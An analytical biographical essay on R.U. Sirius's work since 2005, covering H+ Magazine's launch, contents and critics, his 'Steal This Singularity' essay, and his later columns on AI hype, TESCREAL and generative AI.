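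In 2005 he started two weekly podcasts, *The RU Sirius Show* and *NeoFiles*, and recorded more than eighty interviews. He launched the webzine *10 Zen Monkeys* in September 2006 with Jeff Diehl, who produced the podcasts, and Lou Cabron, both former colleagues from GettingIt.com. His book *True Mutations* (2007) collects his interviews on science, technology and consciousness. Both podcasts stopped in August 2007 when their financial backer pulled out. He may have resumed podcasting, since an interviewer in late 2008 still credited him with at least two podcasts. By then the interview was his usual form, and interviews filled much of his next magazine.

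### How H+ Magazine began

The World Transhumanist Association was changing its name to Humanity+ in 2008 and wanted a magazine to go with the new name. The board's letter to readers in the first issue, H+ Magazine (2008), listed the magazine among the year's achievements, along with the name change, a conference and a fund drive that had raised over $75,000. This was a small organization spending its money on publicity, and three donors had given more than two-thirds of what it raised that year.

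Humanity+ hired Sirius as editor-in-chief and D.C. Spensley, an artist known for his work in the virtual world Second Life, as art director. The first issue came out in October 2008 as a free PDF. Sirius promised to keep editing the magazine for "approximately 300 years", according to the launch notice on Boing Boing (2008).

The publisher was James Clement, a board member who had opened a brew pub, practiced international tax law, and called himself a transhumanist. Fight Aging!'s *A Profile of James Clement's Supercentenarian Research* (2017) credits him with co-founding a futurist magazine, presumably this one. He told KurzweilAI in *h+ transhumanist magazine launched* (2008) that he wanted to reach college students and young professionals and hoped to be in print by the second or third issue.

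From the second issue, a company called Betterhumans LLC replaced Humanity+ as publisher. Betterhumans had been a transhumanist website founded by Simon Smith, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) supplied several of its columnists. Clement later founded a non-profit of the same name for research on aging, according to Betterhumans' *Our Team*, so he was probably behind the company as well. If so, he kept control of the magazine when its owner changed.

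### The editorial

Sirius opens his first editorial, "Humanity Plus: The New Synthesis", with an experiment. When strangers asked what he did, he told them he was working on a transhumanist webzine. Outside a few well-informed circles, nobody knew what he meant, including people who worked at Google and Microsoft. If he mentioned the singularity or an end to aging, he occasionally saw "a glimmer of recognition".

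He then says it matters that more people know the word because many large changes are coming at about the same time: genetic engineering of future children, molecular computing, advanced AI, replaceable body parts, much longer lives and better performance-enhancing drugs. Because specialists discuss each of these separately, he argues, the public will experience them as "a series of isolated shocks", although they affect one another and will together remake society. Sirius values transhumanism because it looks at them together. He thinks most leading politicians and intellectuals are still watching the future "through the rear-view mirror".

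This is a better argument for transhumanism than the usual promise of longer life, because a reader can accept it without wanting any of the technologies. But it depends on the technologies arriving at around the same time. If one arrives decades before the rest, people would do better to study that one closely than to survey them all. The magazine also seldom followed the editorial's recommendation, since most articles in the first issue cover a single technology.

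Sirius added that Humanity+ did not necessarily share every view in its magazine. He said he would spread transhumanist news but also print "dissenting views, darker visions, irreverent humor, and quirky observations", because anything less would be "stiff, boring, and dishonest".

### What the first issue contained

The issue's two main articles on aging took up about six of its forty-one pages. Michael Anissimov, a science writer, explained the program of the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who divides the damage of aging into seven kinds and wants to repair each kind instead of slowing the process that causes it. Sirius then interviewed de Grey and focused on politics. De Grey had written that long-lived people would be less inclined to take risks. Sirius asked whether society would then lose the novelty that risk-takers bring, and whether an authoritarian state could easily control people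 who would preserve their lives at any cost. De Grey answered the second question by saying that only someone from a country that cherished the right to bear arms could ask it. Sirius asked whether nobody would ever again have to risk their life to stop oppression. De Grey retreated to the claim that the danger was too small to affect present choices, since long-standing democracies rarely collapse.

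The longest interview was with Pete Estep, whose InnerSpace Foundation was offering prizes for a device that could put information into the brain and one that could store memories outside it. Sirius suggested that ending psychological misery might do more good than improving memory, partly because troubled people cause the biggest social problems. Estep replied that mental illness research was already well funded, and that more intelligent people would find cures faster. Elsewhere, James Kent, a former publisher of psychedelic magazines, wrote that smart drugs give only a temporary boost and that long-term use can end in psychosis. *Mondo 2000* had treated the subject less carefully. The gadget pages showed a robotic suit that multiplies the wearer's strength, a telephone implanted under the skin, and jewelry for the surface of the eye.

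Only one article, two pages long, appeared under the heading "AI", and it was mostly about a robot. Ben Goertzel, who ran two AI companies, described the iCub, a child-sized humanoid that a consortium had developed with European Union money. Anyone could use and change its designs. He thought humanoid robotics was moving very slowly, partly because neither industry nor governments funded it properly. Sony had dropped its humanoid, and Honda had not released its own to the public. Open development had worked for the Linux operating system and the Firefox browser, and Goertzel hoped it would let AI researchers attach their own software to a shared robot body.

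The iCub robot could play the drums. Goertzel called this "no big trick", but he considered the coordination of hands, feet and hearing a first step toward intelligence in a body. The robot's makers had hardly begun work on learning, language or abstract reasoning. Goertzel did not forecast superhuman AI, and he mentioned the singularity only in his list of links.

The larger questions about AI came up in articles on other subjects. Sirius, who has tended to picture the singularity as people and machines merging, asked Estep whether brain devices might lead to hybrids of humans and advanced AI. Estep said that many very bright people had argued that self-improving AI could be catastrophic for humanity "unless we are an indispensable part of the overall equation". He saw the logic but thought such AI was some way off.

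The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross gave the most specific account of how superhuman AI could harm people without attacking them. Trade depends on guessing what the other side wants and how much it will pay. Minds much better than ours at modeling others would allocate resources more efficiently among themselves, and humans could not evaluate their prices or compete. Stross called this system Economics 2.0.

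Sonia Arrison's article on billionaires who fund futuristic projects shows that others shared the magazine's priorities. Her table lists donations by the investor Peter Thiel of $3.5 million to de Grey's Methuselah Foundation and $500,000 to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

Sirius kept his promise to print dissent, within limits. Stross repeated a friend's name for the singularity, "The Rapture of the Nerds", and suspected that its believers had restated Christian ideas about the end of the world in scientific language. The culture theorist Christopher Dewdney had once hoped that biotechnology would free people to become anything they liked, but concluded, after asking ordinary people what they would do with it, that most would use it to look alike. Mark Pesce, a designer of virtual worlds, complained that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's famous chart of falling computer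 costs missed the important trend, which Pesce thought was the shrinking number of atoms that people can manipulate at once.

All of these people were friendly to transhumanism or had once been. Critics who rejected it outright, such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben, appeared only in the closing humor column, where Joe Quirk compared McKibben to a giant talking skull.

### His position in 2008

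Sirius told Cobb that December that he was a transhumanist and had possibly been one his whole life. Cobb thought it might be the first time Sirius had admitted it. Sirius had been printing transhumanist ideas since 1984, but he was slow to join anything. In *Transhumanist Tech Is A Boner Pill*, an interview with the science-fiction and technology site io9, he distinguished the organized movement from the much larger number of people who would accept some enhancements and refuse others. Someone in the larger group might want better eyes and a backup of their memories but not a life of more than 120 years. Members of the movement, he said, would defend almost anybody's right to almost any enhancement.

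Stross had linked enthusiasm for the singularity with "socially dysfunctional libertarians", a picture Sirius thought was about a decade out of date. He guessed that most transhumanists were moderate liberals who were libertarian about enhancement, which is close to the mixture in his own platform of 2000. He also noticed more emphasis on caution than before, and mentioned the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival. The foundation's *Advisory Board* page lists him as a member.

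He described himself as "a bit on the skeptical side" about the singularity. He doubted that the arrival of superhuman AI would necessarily amount to a singularity, and that anyone could be clear about what the word meant, though he did not say such AI was impossible. He then joked that the singularity would come on December 21, 2012, when he would eat nine mushrooms and the late Terence McKenna would telephone him from hyperspace.

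Sirius took Kurzweil more seriously than the joke suggests, and interviewed him for the magazine. In Sirius's summary, Kurzweil's argument has two steps. First, the power of information technology has kept doubling since long before digital computers, through depressions and world wars. Second, biology and medicine are now becoming information technology, so they should begin to improve at the same speed. Sirius called this "a pretty self-consistent argument", which is faint praise. The second step is the weak one, because scientists can read a genome faster every year but still have to wait to see whether a drug lengthens a human life.

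Sirius said he was "the last person to believe in any doctrine of inevitability". He thought some transhumanist goals might keep receding, although if Kurzweil was right, people could achieve them one after another within about twenty to forty years. He worried most about molecular manufacturing, the hoped-for ability to build things atom by atom, because it could do the most to end scarcity and he saw little sign of progress. He had hoped for a post-scarcity world since his Yippie days, and in 2008 it still mattered more to him than the singularity did.

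### The critics

The cover of the first issue showed a computer-generated woman in a solar-powered hoodie, with a telephone in her lip stud and makeup she could reprogram. io9's *Can Futurism Escape the 1990s?* asked why this future looked almost exactly like the one people had predicted in 1992. The writer answered that people still wanted the same future, but its predicted date kept getting later. Longevity drugs would not come in time for anyone then alive, the writer argued, and the singularity seemed to be getting further away. The writer thought people should plan for smaller gains, such as cures for a few cancers and internet access for most of Africa.

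Sirius agreed with most of the observation when the site interviewed him. He said the themes were "pretty much the same as they were in the '90s", because once people decide that humans can be fundamentally improved, "there are only so many places you can go with that". But he argued that dreams and small projects had since become well-funded projects and even companies. That is a fair reply to the charge of nostalgia, but funding shows only that investors believe in a project. Since then the site has been right about implanted telephones and longevity drugs. It was wrong about AI, to which Sirius had given two pages and which has advanced much faster than either.

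Pete Shanks, writing for a group wary of human genetic engineering, was harsher. In *H+ ≈ Humanity+ ≈ Humanity Plus ≈ WTA ≈ Extropy (etc.)*, Shanks (2008) complained that the eighteen-inch-wide pages were hard to read on a screen and "a real pain to print out". He called the contents "happy talk", and quoted the journalist David Ewing Duncan telling Sirius that the genetic alteration of future generations was only a matter of when and how. He was amused by the editorial's story about baffled strangers, which he thought explained why transhumanists kept renaming their organizations. He also doubted that the autumn of a financial crash was a good time "to rebrand fantasies from the 1990s".

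Sirius had already defended the format in the editorial, where he said he wanted an "artifact", a magazine with limits and an order, rather than a stream of web pages. A year later, a writer in the fourth issue took up the same complaint and argued that new technology should widen people's choices, including the choice to work in old forms. The Finnish blog Mutantti quoted the passage in *H+ Magazine #4* (2009). This is a good reason to make a magazine, but the pages are still hard to read.

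"Happy talk" describes the Duncan interview well, and Sirius rejected Duncan's claim of inevitability. The phrase is unfair to Stross and Dewdney, whom Shanks does not mention. io9's interviewer asked Sirius why he stressed how cool the future would be over its dangers. He replied that if the futurist Jamais Cascio had hired him to edit a magazine about coming crises, people would ask why he was so pessimistic. "Humanity+ hired me to emphasize transhumanism," he said. He had also put the issue together a few months before the crash. His answer is honest, but it makes the magazine sound more like publicity than the "realistic discourse about the human future" he had promised in the editorial.

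He reported over 400,000 clicks on the PDF and "about a 95% positive response", but did not say how he had measured the response. When announcing the next issue, the publisher described the clicks as "400,000+ downloads" (*h+ explores the area where our daily lives and science fiction are*, Nanowerk, 2009). Neither clicks nor downloads show how many people read the magazine.

### From issues to a website

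The second issue came out early in 2009 with the theme "Is the Future Cancelled?" Sirius had told io9 that it would deal with practical problems such as energy, water and economic scarcity, and several articles did. Howard Bloom wrote about solar power from space, and Jason Stoddard about first steps toward post-scarcity. Goertzel asked whether the financial crisis was only a hiccup on the way to superintelligent financial markets. The magazine now had a regular column on AI. Vernor Vinge appeared in an introduction called "Singularity 101". John Shirley, who had made fun of permanent bliss in the first *Mondo 2000*, wrote about cyberpunk for the new century.

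In an announcement in Roy Christopher's *Has the Future Been Canceled?*, Sirius called this the most fully realized issue of any periodical he had worked on since the best days of *Mondo 2000*, and said he was printing a limited number of copies for newsstands. Anarchivism's *H+ (Magazine)* lists five issues by the end of 2009, only one of them in print. There may have been two print issues, because Mutantti reported that a limited paper edition of the fourth was also on its way.

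In 2010 the magazine dropped the issue format that Sirius had defended and became a website that published separate articles. It stopped publishing on June 1. On June 9 Sirius described his plans for a collective history of *Mondo 2000* in a San Francisco talk for dorkbotsf (2010), a group for people who do odd things with electricity. The magazine returned on July 20 with Humanity+ as its publisher again. Its first pieces were an interview with Singularity Institute researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and an article on the BP oil spill by the executive director of Humanity+.

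Sirius gave up the editorship of *H+ Magazine* at some point between late July 2010 and early May 2011. Some accounts give May 2010, but that is when the break before the magazine's relaunch began. KurzweilAI's *H+ Magazine relaunches, published by Humanity+* (2010) states that he would remain as editor and quotes him looking forward to the work. He had left by May 7, 2011, when Danaylov's *R.U. Sirius* (2011) introduced him as a former editor. VICE's *Our QA with RU Sirius* still called him the editor at around that time, and in June 2011 Technoccult's *Acceler8or* (2011) described him as "current (?) editor of H+". Anissimov, Goertzel and others later ran the site.

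## Essays, books and remarks on AI since 2010

After *H+ Magazine*, Sirius kept writing about transhumanism but no longer had an organization to publicize. According to Danaylov, in May 2011 he was about to launch a website with the working title "Accelerator", which soon appeared as Acceler8or. Dangerous Minds' *Fabled Mondo 2000 editor R.U. Sirius returns with Acceler8or* describes it as a blog of links about accelerating technology and transhumanist culture. Its first items included an interview with the musician Genesis Breyer P-Orridge and an essay on *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, a television series in which Adam Curtis argues that computers have failed to liberate people. The site ran until 2012, and in October of that year Sirius published "Steal This Singularity" there, his fullest essay on the subject.

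### Steal This Singularity

The essay opens at the 2012 Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI and related technologies, where Sirius tells a reporter that the first day was pretty interesting. In the version on the Mondo 2000 website, he then takes a wrong turn into San Francisco's Chinatown, moves slowly through the Saturday crowds, and goes home to watch *I'm Still Here*, a film in which the actor Joaquin Phoenix seems to give up acting to become a very bad rapper. IEET reprinted a fuller text, which dwells on a scene where the music producer Sean Combs cannot tell whether Phoenix is mocking him, needs help, or has enough money to pay for a record. Sirius doesn't think the film is all that good, but by bedtime he cannot remember anything he heard at the summit.

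He had been playing with the slogan for several months before that evening, and at first he meant it politically. By "singularity" he meant only a future that technology has radically changed. He argued that neither big capital nor authoritarian government should dominate that future, and that technology would not inherently prevent this, despite what "glib futurists" promised. People would have to prevent it by writing software and campaigning. He called the current trend "extremely ambiguous at best".

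The film also gave him a cultural argument. He wrote that engineers have a limited idea of humanity and that nobody should let them impose it on everyone else. He wanted "the tricksters, the freaks, the surrealists, the hedonists, the outsiders" to hijack the engineers' singularity and keep room in it for things as pointless as Phoenix's prank. At the summit he had noticed no role for artists, almost no mention of sex, and no interest in ecstasy. He also remembered suggesting to Ray Kurzweil, in their *H+* interview, that utopia might involve people being happy. Kurzweil immediately pictured them on a permanent morphine high. Sirius thought that billions of ambitious people armed with the technology of the singularity would probably be scarier than that.

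Sirius thinks the importance of the engineers' blind spot depends on what kind of AI they build. The Kurzweil Library's *Steal This Singularity* (2012), a shortened reprint, gives this part the heading "A diversity of mindstyles". If AI remains a tool that amplifies human abilities, people can use it to live in many different ways. Some will refine their reasoning in communities like the rationality website Less Wrong, others will live in an endless version of the desert arts festival Burning Man, and most will do some of both. But a vastly superior intelligence might replace people, or dominate their original brains if they took it inside themselves. Sirius asks whether anyone would then still dance in ecstasy to James Brown, and what would become of the traits that produced Arthur Rimbaud, Salvador Dalí and Bob Dylan, "people who don't make any goddamn sense". Leary had presented linking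 minds through technology as the next stage of evolution, but here Sirius treats it as a way for people to lose something.

This is a good question even if superhuman AI harms nobody, because a machine could cure every disease and still leave a world with no more Dalís. Hijacking is a poor answer, because an intelligence able to dominate human brains could presumably ignore a prank. Artists can hijack a technology while people control it, so they would have to act earlier, by influencing the companies and governments building the machine. Sirius names no law, form of ownership or software feature that would help them, and he leaves the "more sober political and economic implications" to a later entry.

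Sirius also worries too little about tools. His own political argument implies that a company that owns the tools everyone depends on can restrict people's lives without any superhuman AI. One afternoon at a conference is also weak evidence about a whole movement. He partly admits this when he predicts that some "smarty pants" among the transhumanists has already dealt with his objection.

In an addendum on the Mondo 2000 site, he says the slogan "has almost nothing to do with" the idea of AI smarter than people, and adds, "I just like the name." The political argument doesn't depend on that idea, since it would apply to any powerful technology, but the worry about Rimbaud and James Brown makes little sense without superhuman AI.

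The rest of the addendum is about Abbie Hoffman, whose *Steal This Book* (1971) was a manual for living off the surplus of a rich society. Hoffman also helped start the first magazine for phone phreaks, hobbyists who tricked the telephone network into giving them free calls. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak later sold "blue boxes" for this purpose and put the money into Apple. Sirius concludes that Hoffman's Yippies started the digital revolution. In 2024 he gave The Tonearm a less flattering account. He said that the Reagan administration's deregulation "created the digital revolution" and that left-leaning hobbyists joined in because they wanted ordinary people to have computers. The later account is more convincing, since free phone calls do not explain where the industry got its capital.

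### Transcendence

In 2015 Sirius and Jay Cornell published *Transcendence: The Disinformation Encyclopedia of Transhumanism and the Singularity*. Disinformation was the publisher's imprint. The book is arranged alphabetically, like the 1992 *User's Guide*, which had no entry on the singularity. The word's move into the title had more to do with changes in the field than with Sirius, who had called himself skeptical about the singularity in 2008 and had just written an essay trying to take it away from its believers.

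Nick Gillespie, who had praised *Counterculture Through the Ages*, interviewed both writers about the new book for *Reason*. Before its publication, Sirius appeared on a podcast to discuss the state of the transhumanist movement and what he missed about the 1990s. Technoccult announced the episode in *R.U. Sirius Tells Mindful Cyborgs About Transhumanism*.

### The Mindplex columns

By 2023 Sirius was a columnist for Mindplex, an online magazine that Ben Goertzel had started as a spinoff of SingularityNET, his project combining AI with blockchain. Goertzel, a former columnist for *H+ Magazine*, wanted to use the site to test new tools, including a system for managing writers' and readers' reputations with crypto tokens. Sirius was an odd choice for this, because he was then developing a virtual environment around his song "I'm Against NFTs", an attack on the trade in crypto certificates for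 digital art. He described his columns to The Tonearm as "ambiguous to cynical" and praised Goertzel's love of free speech and sense of humor.

In *AIMania*, Sirius (2023) made fun of that spring's alarm about chatbots. Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others had signed a petition for a pause in AI development, and a *New York Times* reporter had drawn violent fantasies out of Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Sirius thought the reporter had pushed the chatbot. He thought Sydney's messages about wanting to be human and express its identity were so much like social media that they could pass for "a perfect parody of a contemporary person".

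He was harsher about the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written in *Time* that governments should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to stop large AI training runs. Sirius compared this to the American officer in Vietnam who reportedly said he had to destroy a village to save it, and advised keeping Yudkowsky away from fissionable materials. Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and if he is right, some risk of war could be the lesser danger. Sirius does not try to show that Yudkowsky is wrong about AI or that his policy would not prevent that outcome, and a critic has to show one or the other.

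He does better with the "proactionary principle" of the transhumanist philosopher Max More. The better-known precautionary principle advises holding back a technology when people can foresee harm from it. More wants them also to consider the harm of going without it. Sirius gives an example from the 1970s, when many environmentalists opposed spending on space. Satellites have since become the greatest source of data on climate change, and the data support those environmentalists' fears. More trusts markets to produce good technology, but Sirius, adapting an old Google motto, writes that "'Don't be evil' doesn't scale" and considers the profit motive "likely the primary reason for caution".

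He accepted that AI had already helped with drug development, weather mapping and the distribution of Covid vaccines. But he was frightened by its use for fraud, in a culture already full of it, and by the replacement of human customer service with chatbots. On the day he wrote the column, he had been shouting at his phone for a human being. He feared a future in which machines reduce every function to multiple choice and people can't get help with anything that isn't on the list. The column repeats the concern of his 2012 essay, but here the damage comes from an ordinary tool. His claim that the chatbots "aren't that good" referred to the models of early 2023 and is long out of date. His fear of fraud has held up better, because the danger grows as the models improve.

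Two months later, in *Risk and Precarity Part 1*, Sirius (2023) wrote about the people who lose from new technology and partly blamed his own magazine's circle. He calls the cyberculture of the 1990s "at once kindly and brutal". Its promoters promised free information and, eventually, machines that would make any material good from data. They also told everyone to join in or suffer, and few of them thought about people who could not keep up. He quotes Stewart Brand's line that anyone who is not part of the steamroller is "part of the road", and recalls that he and St. Jude had given the figure on the cover of their *Cyberpunk Handbook* a "derisive sneer".

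Many of those people now belong to what the economist Guy Standing calls the precariat, workers without a predictable job or income. Sirius blames monopolies and governments' failure to restrain them at least as much as technology. By 2023 programmers too were "panicking about losing jobs to AI", and he had heard that some Silicon Valley libertarians were warming to a guaranteed income. In *AIMania* he had called the automation of boring jobs a benefit, "albeit one that might require political struggle". As a young man he had expected machines to end wage labor. He still wanted that, but no longer assumed that people would share the proceeds without a fight.

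### TESCREAL and the right turn

In October 2023 Sirius interviewed the philosopher Émile Torres, who helped coin the term TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Torres objects most to a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If there is a 1 percent chance that 10^52 digital lives will one day exist, then even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction, multiplied by that many lives, has a greater expected benefit than saving billions of people alive today. Torres thinks this reasoning is dangerous when very rich people adopt it, because it makes present suffering look trivial.

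Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, agreed about the calculation, which sounded to him like "dormroom stoned nerd brainstorms that just never ended". But he doubted that it was typical. As editor of *H+*, he had mostly heard about longer lives and enhancement, and hardly ever about sacrificing living people to imaginary ones. He asked how many people in Silicon Valley's boardrooms believed the whole set of ideas. Torres conceded that many would not even use the word "transhumanism", though they might fund projects to put AI into their brains. Sirius also defended Goertzel, whom Torres counts as a central figure, as a humanist who wants to "lift everybody". Sirius may be biased, since Goertzel owned the magazine's parent project, but his objection is fair, because it is hard to predict what people will do from a label that covers both Goertzel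 and those who would write off most of humanity.

Sirius told the people who hired him for *H+* that he was "a leftist with a libertarian streak". One of them said he was too, and another was not sure about the libertarian streak. Sirius thinks transhumanism's public image changed when Peter Thiel and Elon Musk became its best-known supporters and attracted people who shared their politics. Far-right writers then took up transhumanist themes, and he could see how a "glorious future" might appeal to "a certain type of fascist sensibility". His account explains the money less well, because Thiel was already a donor in 2008, when the first issue of *H+* listed his gifts to research on aging and AI. Sirius told The Tonearm that he thought Humanity+ had also taken money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. He said that people with an expensive project accept a billionaire's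 help, and "it all turns out to be part of the problem".

With Torres he defined the singularity much as Vinge had, but left out his own glossary's condition that people take the AIs inside themselves. He has also used the word more loosely, telling The Tonearm that the arrival of a billion people online was "a social singularity" because nobody understood what was happening or what it was doing to them.

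### Generative AI as remix

Sirius explained his view of generative AI most clearly in the same interview, which The Tonearm's podcast released on May 9, 2024. He said he liked using ChatGPT and did not regard it as theft from writers and artists. "It's remix culture, just like we always did," he said, comparing it to sampling. He supported artists who objected to big companies making money from AI and to people doing "crap work" with it, but he thought the result was legitimate when creative people "start messing around with it".

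The comparison with sampling works for an artist who uses AI, but less well for the company that trained the model. When Negativland sampled U2, a small band borrowed from a famous one, and U2's label crushed it. With generative AI, very large companies copy the work of people who mostly have little money or power. Sirius sides with the artists because he sees this difference, but he does not say whether a company should need an artist's permission, or owe payment, before it trains on the work. When his interviewer suggested that artists should have some say, Sirius recommended a book Cory Doctorow had co-written about how corporations get between artists and their audiences and take most of the money. Artists may also refuse permission for reasons other than money.

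The interviewer also quoted the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff as saying that AI had turned out to be "just another interface to capitalism". Sirius replied, "That's true." This brief assent fits the columns of the year before, but he did not take it as a reason to stop using AI. On *The Internet’s lost promise and paths to freedom*, a Trust Revolution podcast from after September 2024, he said that if *Mondo 2000* had one message, it was to be like the performance artist Laurie Anderson and "use the tools as creatively as is possible".

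His general mood was darker than that. He told The Tonearm that people could still be optimistic about technology until the Arab Spring collapsed. He took a fully dystopian view of "the entire situation", including climate change, but not of technology itself.

Asked what had happened to transhumanism, Sirius said it had always contained both a humanist impulse to give everyone better lives and an impulse to leave the "sorry specimens" behind, often in the same person. As he paraphrased it, many transhumanists would bring the gift to the masses if they could, "but if not, we're the hell out of here". He recalled Allen Ginsberg's old complaint against Leary, so he did not claim that billionaires had introduced the second impulse. But he thought the billionaires were fooling themselves, because space colonies were still very far off and the rich had nowhere to go "other than underground".

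### The history of Mondo 2000

By then Sirius was putting most of his effort into music. He finds lyrics easier than essays, partly because nobody can hold him to what they say. He writes for a band called Phriendz, whose song "Degens and Phriendz" was for a film about crypto gamblers. In April 2025, *Cyberculture pioneer RU Sirius's new album of "rhymes against reality"* (Pescovitz, 2025) announced an album with the band. That June, Boing Boing advertised a San Francisco evening with Sirius, Phriendz and several *Mondo 2000* veterans, including Rudy Rucker. Advance copies of a CD, *The Kings of Deliria*, were on sale there, according to Voidstar, and the proceeds went to Gray Area, an arts organization that had lost federal funding.

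He also revived *Mondo 2000* as a website in 2017, and spent more than a decade trying to publish the magazine's history. He announced the project in 2010 and sought crowdfunding for it on Kickstarter. He planned an "open-source" history with many contributors, though he would write most of it himself. He never finished it. In a note above an extract on the *Mondo 2000* site, he wrote that a new book was in preparation for Zero Books, a left-wing publisher.

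The book reached galleys. Sirius says a "palace revolution" then removed the publisher, Doug Lane, and the former owners who took over wanted to be rid of Lane's authors. He complains that they sent him strange editorial comments, including a demand that he prove something negative he had written about Donald Trump. Publishers often ask for evidence of damaging claims, though the new owners may well have wanted him gone. In the 1990s an album by his band Mondo Vanilli had failed to come out on Nothing Records, and he has resolved to be more careful about the names of companies he signs with.

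Shira Chess came across the magazine in an archive in 2023, while researching a book on the occult in internet culture. She had not been a fan in the 1990s, which makes her a useful co-author for Sirius, who is writing about his own fame. On September 24, 2024, they announced a contract with Strange Attractor Press for their history of the magazine, *Freaks in the Machine*. The comics writer Grant Morrison is to write the foreword. *Freaks in the Machine*, her department's page about the book at the University of Georgia's Grady College, describes it as part memoir, part history and part critical analysis. In mid-2026, the publisher's *Coming Soon* page listed the book under "2027 onwards".

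The unconfirmed story about Bill Clinton shows why the book needs more than memoir. In Sirius's version, set in a weekend radio program, Clinton has already been reading the magazine. In the version Chess heard, reporters ask Clinton about his plans before Labor Day in 1992, when he was still a candidate, and he says he will be reading it. She thinks the story plausible, but reporters followed Clinton closely that autumn, and any of them would have had reason to report such a reply. Even if he said it, he may have been joking.

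Chess has interviewed dozens of people for the book and calls them "deeply unreliable narrators". Gracie, the former columnist, thanked Chess in a comment under her article for sorting out a history whose narrators were unreliable on purpose and "often too high to remember things".
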